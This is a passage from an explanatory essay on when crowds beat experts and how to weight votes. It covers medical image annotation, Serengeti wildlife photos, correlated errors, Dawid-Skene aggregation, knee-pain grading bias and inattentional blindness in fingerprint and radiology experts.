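A different crowd did much better at recognizing types of skin lesion. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) analyzed the answers of 315 people who used a phone app to sort images into seven types, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Participants were right on 42.7 percent of the test images on average, but the most common answer among 21 to 25 votes per image was right on 78.2 percent. The researchers compare this with 74.7 percent for a single dermatologist, which the crowd matched with eight votes per image.

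Condorcet's version of the theorem covers only two answers, so this result doesn't contradict it, even though the average participant was wrong more often than right. List and Goodin extend the theorem to any number of answers, with the most popular one winning. Each judge then only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose there are five options, and each voter has a 35 percent chance of choosing the right one, a 20 percent chance of choosing one particular wrong one, and a 15 percent chance of choosing each of the others. With 51 independent voters, the right answer wins 88 percent of the time. The average participant was right 42.7 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the seven types of lesion, so the right answer may have been their most likely choice.

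The 42.7 percent average also understates the accuracy of a typical vote, because it counts someone who answered a handful of images the same as someone who answered thousands. The 60 most active people, about a fifth of the participants, supplied 76.6 percent of all the answers, and people who answered more tended to be more accurate. Averaging over answers instead of people gives an accuracy of 58.1 percent on the test images.

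The participants were also learning as they went. Three quarters of the images they saw were training images with known diagnoses, and the app told them after each one whether they were right. Daily cash prizes depended on their accuracy on these images. The most active people may have been more accurate because they had more practice, or because those who did badly lost interest and left.

Few of the participants were strictly lay people, since only 10.3 percent said they had no medical experience. Medical students made up 56.5 percent, pre-medical students 8.8 percent, and doctors or nurse practitioners about 10 percent. Most participants had no experience in dermatology, though, so the result supports using people with general medical knowledge in place of specialists.

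The claim that the crowd beat a dermatologist calls for some caution, because the dermatologists' score of 74.7 percent comes from another study and its range of 70.8 to 78.6 percent includes the crowd's score. One dermatologist is also an easy comparison for a group of more than 20. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, pooling the opinions of three dermatologists was enough to outperform the best individual. Hasan and colleagues did not compare their crowd with such a panel.

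Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, collected the data. It sells medical labeling, so it benefits if readers conclude that its crowd can replace experts. Duhaime, one of the three authors, co-founded the company, according to an article by Winn. The figures could still be right, but a test by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gain with the same seven types of lesion. One "nonexpert" was right 58.6 percent of the time, eight together 68.5 percent, and one expert 68.4 percent. But the researchers counted people as experts only if they had more than ten years' experience with a dermatoscope. Of everyone who registered, 44 percent were board-certified dermatologists and another 26 percent were training to become dermatologists.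 Only 37 of the people whose answers were analyzed met the standard for experts, so the 1,208 nonexperts must have included many dermatologists. The study therefore supports pooling doctors' opinions but is weak evidence about lay people.

### Weighting the votes

The app tested its users continually, so Hasan and colleagues could weight each person's vote by the share of training images that person had got right. This raised the crowd's accuracy from 78.2 to 79.6 percent. The best methods, which also discarded the weaker participants, reached about 80.5 percent. Weighting added only a little to the benefit of having many votes.

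Even that small gain depended on how many images the researchers used to estimate each person's accuracy. With only one to five per person, weighting did worse than equal votes, and it took about 20 to match or beat them. The next section explains how to derive weights for judges who differ in skill or share errors.

Keeping only the best person's answer to each image is simpler, and it gave an overall accuracy of 78.0 percent, almost the same as the whole crowd's. But 60 percent of the test images showed ordinary moles, so overall accuracy depended mostly on that type. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for each of the seven types and averaged the results, which gives rare types as much influence as common ones. On this measure the best person's answers fell to 69.0 percent, while the whole crowd still scored 78.2. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could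 have thrown away most of the votes without noticing that accuracy on the rarer types had dropped.

### Lung ultrasound

Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, also asked users of the same app to check lung ultrasound clips for B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. Each clip had no B-lines, separate ones, or ones that had merged into a band. Six experts with advanced training labeled 198 test clips, and their majority answer became the reference standard. The crowd matched that standard on 87.9 percent of clips, and the average expert matched it on 85.0 percent. The difference was not statistically significant.

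Each expert had an advantage in this comparison because their own vote helped set the standard. When the researchers scored each expert against the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the crowd. But the crowd also had an advantage, because users had practiced on 195 other clips labeled by the same six experts and so had learned this panel's habits as well as the general skill. The results therefore show how well the crowd could predict the panel's answers rather than the actual condition of the patients' lungs.

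The app also counted an answer only if the user had been right on at least 80 percent of recent clips with known labels. Of 426 users, 114 passed this test, and about a third of the answers counted. Duhaime, the co-founder of Centaur Labs, was also a researcher on this study.

The crowd's overall score hides its weakness on clips with separate B-lines. The crowd agreed with the panel on 50 percent of these clips, and the experts agreed with it on 63.9 percent. There were only 36 such clips, so this gap may be partly luck. On clips without B-lines, the crowd agreed with the panel 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the experts. These clips made up 70 percent of the test, which favored the crowd. If each type of clip counts equally, the crowd scores 76.1 percent and the experts 78.2. The clips with separate B-lines would matter most to a hospital that wants to detect early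 signs of fluid.

### Wildlife in the Serengeti

The successful crowds described so far all had feedback and a good deal of medical training. The volunteers of Snapshot Serengeti, a website for identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania, had no formal training and took no test before they started. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 28,000 people classified 1.51 million images, with an average of 27 people per image. Individual volunteers were right about 85 percent of the time. The most popular answer agreed with the expert-checked identification on 97.9 percent of 3,829 images, compared with 96.6 percent for individual experts. Experts who look through thousands of photographs get tired and sometimes click on the wrong animal.

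The volunteers had help from the site, which let them narrow down 48 species and groups by features such as horn shape, color and tail, so experts had already decided which features mattered. Many of the animals were also familiar, and volunteers correctly identified every giraffe and hippopotamus in the sample.

Rare species were much harder. When the volunteers' answer was "jackal", it was right 70 percent of the time, and when it was "aardwolf", a small relative of the hyena, only 50 percent. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy remained low even with 30 votes. Across all images, five votes gave about 90 percent accuracy, and it took about 20 to approach 98 percent. If mistakes had been independent, five volunteers who were each right 85 percent of the time would have had a correct majority on 97 percent of images, but the mistakes were concentrated on certain images.

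Fortunately, the volunteers tended to disagree about those images. Swanson and colleagues measured disagreement with a score called evenness:

Evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here S is the number of different species that volunteers named for an image, and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. Evenness is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 1 when they are split equally. If nine of ten people say "zebra" and one says "wildebeest", it is 0.47. If 15 votes split 7, 5 and 3 among three species, it is 0.95. The crowd was right on 99.8 percent of images with evenness below 0.5 and on 85 percent of those above 0.5. A project can therefore accept the crowd's answer when evenness is low and send the other images to an expert.

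For studies of a rare animal, Swanson and colleagues recommend that an expert review uncertain images labeled as that animal or as anything that looks like it. An expert who reviewed only the images labeled "striped hyena" would miss any striped hyena that most people mistook for a more common species.

Their test may have slightly overstated the crowd's accuracy. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or found an image difficult. When an expert and the crowd agreed on an image that looked easy, nobody rechecked it, so mistakes they shared could have stayed in the answer key.

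### When more votes help

A crowd's success depends more on which cases its members get wrong than on how often they are wrong. The Serengeti volunteers and the skin-lesion crowd made many mistakes, but the right answer was still the most popular one on most images. On the fingerprint lookalikes, the wrong answer, "same", was at least as popular as "different", so adding more people would not have helped.

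Feedback can change which answer is popular. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* (2021), Fiechter and Kornell showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. People tend to guess too low on tasks like this, so averaging their guesses leaves an error. The researchers modeled the average squared error, as a proportion of the true number, for a crowd of t people:

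Error = a/t + b

The first part comes from differences between people and shrinks as the crowd grows. The second part is the error they share, which stays the same regardless of crowd size. For untrained people, a was 0.10 and b was 0.045. For a second group, who first did 12 practice rounds and learned the right answer each time, a was 0.024 and b was 0.003. One trained person therefore had an expected error of 0.027, lower than the 0.045 expected from an unlimited number of untrained people.

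Twelve rounds of practice probably wouldn't be enough for fingerprints, where the relevant details are much harder to see. The novices in the fingerprint experiment got no such practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether pooling would work after training. A new experiment could test this by giving novices a few hundred fingerprint pairs with feedback, dropping the novices who didn't improve, and pooling the judgments of the rest, as the medical app did.

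Crowds like these can extend expert labels to more cases, but giving them feedback requires answers that somebody already trusts. The skin-lesion crowd practiced on 10,015 images whose diagnoses came from biopsies, follow-up visits and expert panels, among other methods. The researchers put the cost of eight crowd votes at about ten cents per image, which excludes the cost of obtaining those diagnoses. In the ultrasound study, the experts spent an average of 1.7 hours each labeling 393 clips, and the crowd could then label almost 2,000 more.

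Developers also need trusted answers to find out whether a crowd is good enough. They can set aside some items with known answers, including enough of every rare or easily confused type, and compare how often a majority of three people and a majority of nine are right. If accuracy rises with the number of votes, more voters will probably help. If it falls for one type, as it seems to have done for novices judging lookalike fingerprints, developers should retrain the voters on that type or give those items to experts.

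## How much weight an expert's vote should carry

A majority vote gives experts and lay judges equal weight. If we know how often each judge is right, the group can do better by giving the more accurate judges more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how much weight each judge should get. Their result assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone votes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) state in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*.

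Suppose an expert whom tests have shown to be right 90 percent of the time answers A, and a lay judge who is right 60 percent of the time answers B. If A is true, the chance of getting these two votes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If B is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A is therefore six times as likely as B. The expert's vote multiplied the odds on A by 9, which is 0.9/0.1, and the lay judge's vote divided them by 1.5, which is 0.6/0.4. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each judge's vote gets the weight

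w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's chance of being right. One adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. This always selects the answer that the votes make more probable, so no other rule can be right more often.

The expert's weight is 2.20 and each lay judge's is 0.41. Five lay judges who all disagree with the expert have a combined weight of 2.03, and six have 2.43, so it takes six to outvote the expert. Even then, their answer has only a 56 percent chance of being right. In a larger crowd, the combined weight depends on the margin, so a split of 13 to 7 against the expert carries the same weight as six votes to none.

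A group with equal votes can be less accurate than its expert alone. If this expert joins ten such lay judges and everyone has one vote, the majority is right 81 percent of the time. With the weights above, the group is right 90.6 percent of the time. The lay judges improve on the expert's accuracy only slightly, because they overrule the expert only when at least eight of the ten disagree with the expert.

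A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40 percent of the time gets −0.41, so the group should count that judge's vote for the other side. If all the judges are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) gives more general conditions under which a simple majority gives the same answer as the best possible rule.

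If one answer is more common than the other, the sum also includes the log-odds of its base rate. A species that appears in one photograph in a thousand starts at −6.91. Three experts with weights of 2.20 who all report it bring the total to −0.32, so they are still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculation changes if the lay judges tend to be wrong about the same items. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the judges always err together. Correlation makes the average of n votes vary more from item to item, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group is then roughly as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

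Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.2, ten judges count as 3.6 and a hundred as 4.8. The effective number always stays below 1/r, which is 5 here. Five lay judges have a combined weight of 2.03, less than the expert's, so on this approximation no crowd of lay judges can outvote the expert. At r = 0.1 the limit is 10, and it takes 11 unanimous lay judges to outvote the expert instead of six.

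Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence implies another. Nine language models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and groups of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8. The figure for people is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and so missed any mistake that most of them shared.

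Accurate judges can share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges of which of two replies was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

The effective number can be badly wrong for a particular vote, and a divided crowd can be far more trustworthy than a unanimous one. Suppose that on one item in five, something about the photograph makes all 100 lay judges give the same answer, which is right 60 percent of the time, and that they judge the other items independently. The correlation is again 0.2. When the crowd is unanimous, the item is almost certainly one of those that make everyone answer alike, so the 100 votes together should carry the weight of a single lay judge, 0.41. A split of 60 to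 40 can only come from the other items, where a margin of 20 votes has a weight of 8.1, easily enough to outweigh the expert.

### When the two kinds of error differ

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which answer a judge gets wrong, as happened with the novices in the fingerprint experiment by Robson and colleagues. Each answer therefore needs its own weight. The weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the judge gives the answer when it is true divided by the chance that the judge gives it when it is false.

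| Answer | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says "same" | 0.769 / 0.118 = 6.5 | 1.87 |
| Expert says "different" | 0.882 / 0.231 = 3.8 | 1.34 |
| Novice says "same" | 0.703 / 0.521 = 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Novice says "different" | 0.479 / 0.297 = 1.61 | 0.48 |

If an expert says "different", it takes five independent novices saying "same" to outweigh that answer. If the expert says "same", four novices saying "different" are barely enough, and a slightly different sample of people might have made it five.

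Fewer novices are needed to overrule an expert's "same" than an expert's "different", even though "same" is the expert's stronger answer. An answer carries more weight when it goes against a judge's usual bias. Experts lean toward "different", so their "same" carries about 1.4 times the weight of their "different", while novices lean toward "same", so their "different" carries about 1.6 times the weight of their "same". When an expert says "same" and novices say "different", both answers therefore carry extra weight, but the novices' answer gains more.

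This also means that an even split among novices is evidence that the prints don't match. If five say "same" and five say "different", the odds are 2.4 to 1 in favor of "different". The votes favor a match only when more than about 62 percent of novices say "same".

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. A large group of independent voters can be almost always right about both kinds of case if the share of votes it requires for a "yes" is between its members' false alarm rate and their hit rate. For these novices, that range is 52 to 70 percent. A simple majority of 101 independent novices would wrongly match two thirds of the non-matching pairs. If at least 63 had to say "same", they would wrongly match about 2.5 percent and still recognize 97 percent of the true matches.

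A crowd with those figures would be better than a single examiner, but real novices are unlikely to do so well. The results of Tangen and colleagues suggest that some pairs mislead most novices, and a higher threshold cannot correct that. A higher threshold would still be worth trying, since it only requires recounting votes that people have already cast.

### Finding the weights with test questions

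So far, the judges' accuracies have been known. The most direct way to estimate them is to give every judge some items with known answers and use the share each gets right. But short tests produce unreliable weights. A lay judge who is right 60 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of getting five out of five, and the formula then assigns an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the weight to 1.79, still more than four times the correct weight for this judge. With 20 items, the same judge would get 18 or more right less than once in 200 attempts. This is consistent with the results from the skin-lesion crowd, where weighting needed about 20 test images per person to match or beat equal votes.

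Berend and Kontorovich also analyze a more cautious rule for short tests, which sets an expert's weight at their observed accuracy minus one half. No weight can then exceed 0.5, so a group can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for scoring experts' estimates of quantities. For each quantity, experts typically give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. They do this for the quantities that matter and for test quantities whose true values the organizers know or will soon learn. An expert's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance.

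Overconfidence lowers this score sharply. Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, the truth falls below the range once, above it once, and in each half of the range four times, which gives a score of about 0.83. For the second, it falls below the range four times, above it four times, and in each half once, which gives a score of about 0.000005. Cooke's method multiplies this accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but an expert whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

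In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021) applied the method to senior staff at English primary schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wanted to know how many people a typical child or teacher met at close range on a school day, a question on which there was very little data. Of 34 volunteers, 27 answered the test questions fully enough to receive a weight. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* cites a review of 73 studies that used such tests. The review found that weighting by performance improved group judgments.

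### Finding the weights without answers

Trusted answers are often expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of skill in the judgments themselves, such as consistency. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that divides how much a judge's ratings vary between different items by how much they vary when the judge rates the same item again. A good judge should tell different cases apart and give the same case the same rating each time. But a consistent judge, such as a bumblebee expert, can still be wrong every time. A teacher who graded essays only by their length would get an excellent score on this index.

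Agreement between judges is another possible sign. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Their example was a patient's medical record, where nobody knows the true answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model, which has two kinds of unknown quantity. One is how common each true answer k is, written πₖ. The other is an error table for each judge j, which gives the chance θⱼ(k, l) that the judge answers l when the truth is k. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

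1. Guess the true answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and work out how common each answer is and how often each judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for each item:

   P(truth is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, judge 1's answer) × θ₂(k, judge 2's answer) × …

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of firm guesses, until the results stop changing.

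Step 3 uses likelihood ratios as in the fingerprint example, but the algorithm has estimated them itself. This can be more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong more often than right. With three annotators per item, a majority vote was right 81.2 percent of the time and Dawid and Skene's algorithm 88.2 percent.

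The multiplication in step 3 assumes that judges err independently. If they don't, the algorithm can give more weight to the less accurate judges. Suppose an expert and two lay judges examine 100 pairs of fingerprints, of which 50 match and 50 do not. Of the non-matching pairs, 20 are lookalikes. The expert is right about all 100 pairs. Both lay judges call every lookalike "same" and are right about the other 80 pairs.

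The majority vote in step 1 labels 70 pairs "same" and 30 "different". Measured against these labels, both lay judges appear perfect, and the expert appears to have missed 20 matches. In step 3, the algorithm therefore labels all the lookalikes "same", and nothing changes after that. It estimates that the lay judges are right 100 percent of the time and the expert 80 percent, when the reverse is true.

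Starting from better guesses does not solve the problem. Suppose the algorithm starts from the expert's answers but allows a 1 percent chance that the expert misses a match. The estimated probability that the lookalikes match is 6 percent in the first round, then 14, 31 and 58 percent in the next three. If two independent judges each erred on 40 percent of the 50 non-matching pairs, they would disagree on about 24 of them. These two judges never disagree, so the algorithm assigns a higher probability to their being right than to their making 20 identical mistakes.

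Real judges rarely share errors this completely, but Kohli's results suggest that the problem can occur in practice. With nine language models as judges, Dawid and Skene's algorithm was right 70.7 percent of the time on one set of questions, while a plain majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. On three other sets, the algorithm was at most 0.8 percentage points better than the majority.

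Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between two judges who often agree can count for less. They tested this method with six language models on three tasks. When the models judged whether a passage answered a question, the method was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a weighted vote that treated the judges as independent and 80 percent for a plain majority. It was also 7 percentage points more accurate than the weighted vote on each of the other two tasks, detecting toxic comments and checking summaries.

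Even this method might fail on the fingerprint example. Once a model allows judges to share errors, the votes could equally mean that the lay judges share a mistake about 20 pairs or that the expert does badly on them. The true answers to a few of the lookalikes would show which explanation is right. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

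Dawid and Skene's algorithm also assumes every item has one true answer, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out. If people find a joke offensive for different reasons, or have different tastes, the algorithm still picks one answer and records the others as errors.

### Asking people what others will say

People who know a little-known fact often realize that few others know it. The "surprisingly popular" rule uses this to find cases where the majority is wrong. Everyone answers the question and predicts how many others will give the same answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

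Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the method by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Most people say yes, but Reno is farther west. Suppose 30 percent of people know this and expect 15 percent of others to agree with them. The other 70 percent expect only 10 percent to say "west". The average prediction for "west" is then 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 percent. The actual figure, 30 percent, is higher than predicted, so the method selects "west", while a majority vote would select "east".

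Rutchick and colleagues tested the rule on future events. They defined experts by their scores on a knowledge test, except in the basketball study, where they recruited mainly from online fan and betting forums and analyzed all participants together. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Everyone: majority | Everyone: surprisingly popular | Tested experts: majority | Tested experts: surprisingly popular |
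|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (216 games) | 53.9 | 51.4 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| US elections (110 races) | 79.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| Basketball (465 games) | 65.9 | 67.3 | – | – |

The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among knowledgeable people, but the gains amount to a few games or races in each study and could be luck. It did worse among people who merely called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about politics, getting 71.8 percent correct while their majority got 77.3 percent.

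Future events may be a hard test for the rule, since nobody knows the result of next Sunday's game the way some people know where Reno is. The rule seems better suited to questions like the ferret labels, where a few voters might recognize the species and expect others to miss it. But if no voter recognizes the animal, their predictions won't reveal the mistake.

### Choosing experts by reputation

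Most organizations choose experts by their credentials or seniority instead of testing them. Credentials do help to separate experts from the public. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 lay people in April 2020. The experts' median forecast for UK deaths from COVID-19 by the end of the year was 30,000, and the lay people's was 20,000. The official count was 75,346. Participants also gave a range that they were 75 percent sure contained the true number. Only 36 percent of the experts' ranges did, compared with 10 percent of the lay people's, so the experts were badly overconfident, though less so than the lay people.

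Credentials are much less useful for ranking one expert above another. Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues. In five cases out of six, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as, or better than, that of its most highly regarded member. Among fingerprint examiners, following the most experienced person in a group also helped less than taking a majority vote.

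Other researchers have found much the same in forecasts of whether published experiments will hold up when repeated. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no detectable relationship between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but a moderate one between accuracy and numeracy test scores. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that researchers were slightly less accurate about studies in their own specialty, possibly because they were more optimistic about them, although the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

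Seniority does sometimes correlate with skill. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* reports that people who graded the quality of a Chinese herbal medicine were more accurate the longer their careers had been. Burgman and colleagues suggest that experience helps most when feedback is quick and unambiguous. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but an ecologist who estimates the size of a frog population may never find out.

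A lay person who needs an expert usually can't judge the arguments when two experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence the lay person might use to choose between them: how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what qualifications each has, whether either has a bias or an interest in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

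All five have weaknesses. A good debater may be wrong, and the institutions that grant qualifications may need checking too. Goldman is particularly doubtful about counting supporters. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever the guru said, they are as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Each follower's likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a thousand followers add no weight to the guru's own opinion.

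Goldman puts the most hope in track records, because a lay person can sometimes check an expert's answer without being able to produce it. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Burgman and colleagues applied the same principle in their workshops by basing some test questions on unpublished experimental results. Participants could not have read the answers, and the organizers could mark them without being experts themselves. They also met little resistance, as only one of 124 professionals refused to have their estimates used.

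## When experts are wrong together

Weighting votes helps when some experts are more accurate than others, but no set of weights can correct a mistake that all the experts make. Their agreement makes the mistake look well supported, and an algorithm that estimates skill from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, will rate them as more accurate because of it. Experts are also prone to errors that lay people may not share, because experts learn the same methods and often work from the same files. The cause of a shared error affects what can expose it and whether a lay majority would have done better.

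### A scale that misses some patients' pain

Doctors commonly grade knee arthritis from an X-ray on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may be adding to their pain, in which case psychological or social support might help. Or their knees may have damage that the scale misses, which might be treated with physical therapy, medication or surgery.

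*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study in which Pierson and colleagues used a neural network to separate these explanations. The data covered 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Radiologists had graded their X-rays, and the participants had filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. Their answers were scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained the network on data from 2,877 participants to predict this score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295.

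Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse on average than other patients. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity explains, the researchers fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. If severity explained the whole gap, b would be zero. The researchers repeated the analysis for patients with lower incomes and for those without a college degree. The percentages in the table come from unrounded figures.

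| Gap in pain by | Gap, in points | Left after radiologists' grades | Left after network's predictions | Explained by grades | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The radiologists and the network had the same X-rays, and the main difference was the label. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades, and its predictions accounted for 87 percent of the variation in those grades. A developer who trained on the grades would have built a good imitation of a radiologist, and would presumably have copied the scale's blind spot too. Using the grades to evaluate the pain network would have been worse, because the network would have looked like a failure. When the researchers converted its predictions into five grades,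 these matched the radiologists' grades only 49 percent of the time.

The result also depended on whose pain reports the network was trained on. A version trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. Versions trained on diverse groups of the same size explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grades. The improvement therefore came partly from training the network to predict pain and partly from including Black patients' reports of it.

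One objection is that reported pain is also a subjective label. Two people with the same pain may give different answers, and mood or lack of sleep can make pain worse. Grote and Keeling point out that the study treats the questionnaire as ground truth and attributes the gap to the knee without a causal explanation.

The researchers reply that the network predicted pain from X-rays alone. If the extra pain came only from stress, or from how some people fill in questionnaires, an X-ray should not help predict it. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else."

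This reply fails if the network was using the X-ray to guess the patient's characteristics. An X-ray can reveal a patient's weight, and perhaps race, so a network could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage. But the network's predictions remained strongly related to pain after the researchers accounted for race, income and education, and they were more accurate than the grades within each of these groups and at each level of body weight. Among patients who started with equal pain, a prediction one standard deviation worse was also associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

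These checks make the reply convincing for part of the gap. Stress may well explain some of the other 57 percent. Years of heavy physical work could also leave visible marks on a knee and cause pain in other ways. The network accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10 percent for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features it used. Leskovec's statement is too strong, but the X-rays evidently contain information about pain that the grades leave out.

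The missing information may affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they used the network instead of the grades to identify severe arthritis, while keeping the total number of severe knees the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified doubled from 11 to 22 percent. The study cannot show whether those operations would relieve the pain.

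The mismatch between grades and pain also appears in more recent data. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to sort 20,030 patients of a large US health system into three groups. Black patients made up 54 percent of the group whose pain was high relative to the damage on their X-rays, compared with 29 percent of the group with the most severe visible damage. The high-pain group was less likely to have a knee replaced later, even after the researchers accounted for pain, grade and race. A deep-learning program assigned the grades in this dataset using the old scale.

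In this case, the patients supplied the evidence: how much their own knees hurt, which nobody could see on an X-ray. A crowd of lay people reading the X-rays would probably have done worse than the radiologists, and if someone had taught them the scale, they would have learned its omissions as well.

### Trained not to notice

Experts learn which details to ignore, so they may all overlook the same thing. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people concentrating on a task miss something unexpected but fully visible. In the best-known demonstration, people counted passes in a basketball video, and about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

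In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts, ten of them trainees, and 40 novices to judge six pairs of prints each. For half of the participants, they had hidden a small image of a gorilla near the edge of one print in the last pair. For the other half, a large gorilla covered most of that print, formed by thickened ridges, as if the finger had pressed harder there.

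| | Analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Noticed the small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Pairs judged correctly, all six trials | 93% | 69% |
| Average time spent on the last pair | 108 seconds | 55 seconds |

The analysts were much better at matching prints and spent twice as long on the last pair, yet fewer of them noticed the large gorilla. Robson and Tangen think the analysts' skill caused this. Fingers press unevenly, so analysts learn to see past thick ridges. The gorilla had no bearing on whether the prints matched, so missing it did not hurt their judgments.

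The evidence for this difference is weak. If two more analysts had noticed the large gorilla, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. It was also not significant when Robson and Tangen counted only the people who mentioned the gorilla during the trial, excluding those who reported seeing it only when asked afterward.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a similar test, in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set of scans contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it, so the experiment is not evidence that expertise made the radiologists less observant.

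Missing a gorilla is harmless, but radiologists can miss a tumor in the same way. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in chest scans, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and years of experience made no difference to who reported it.

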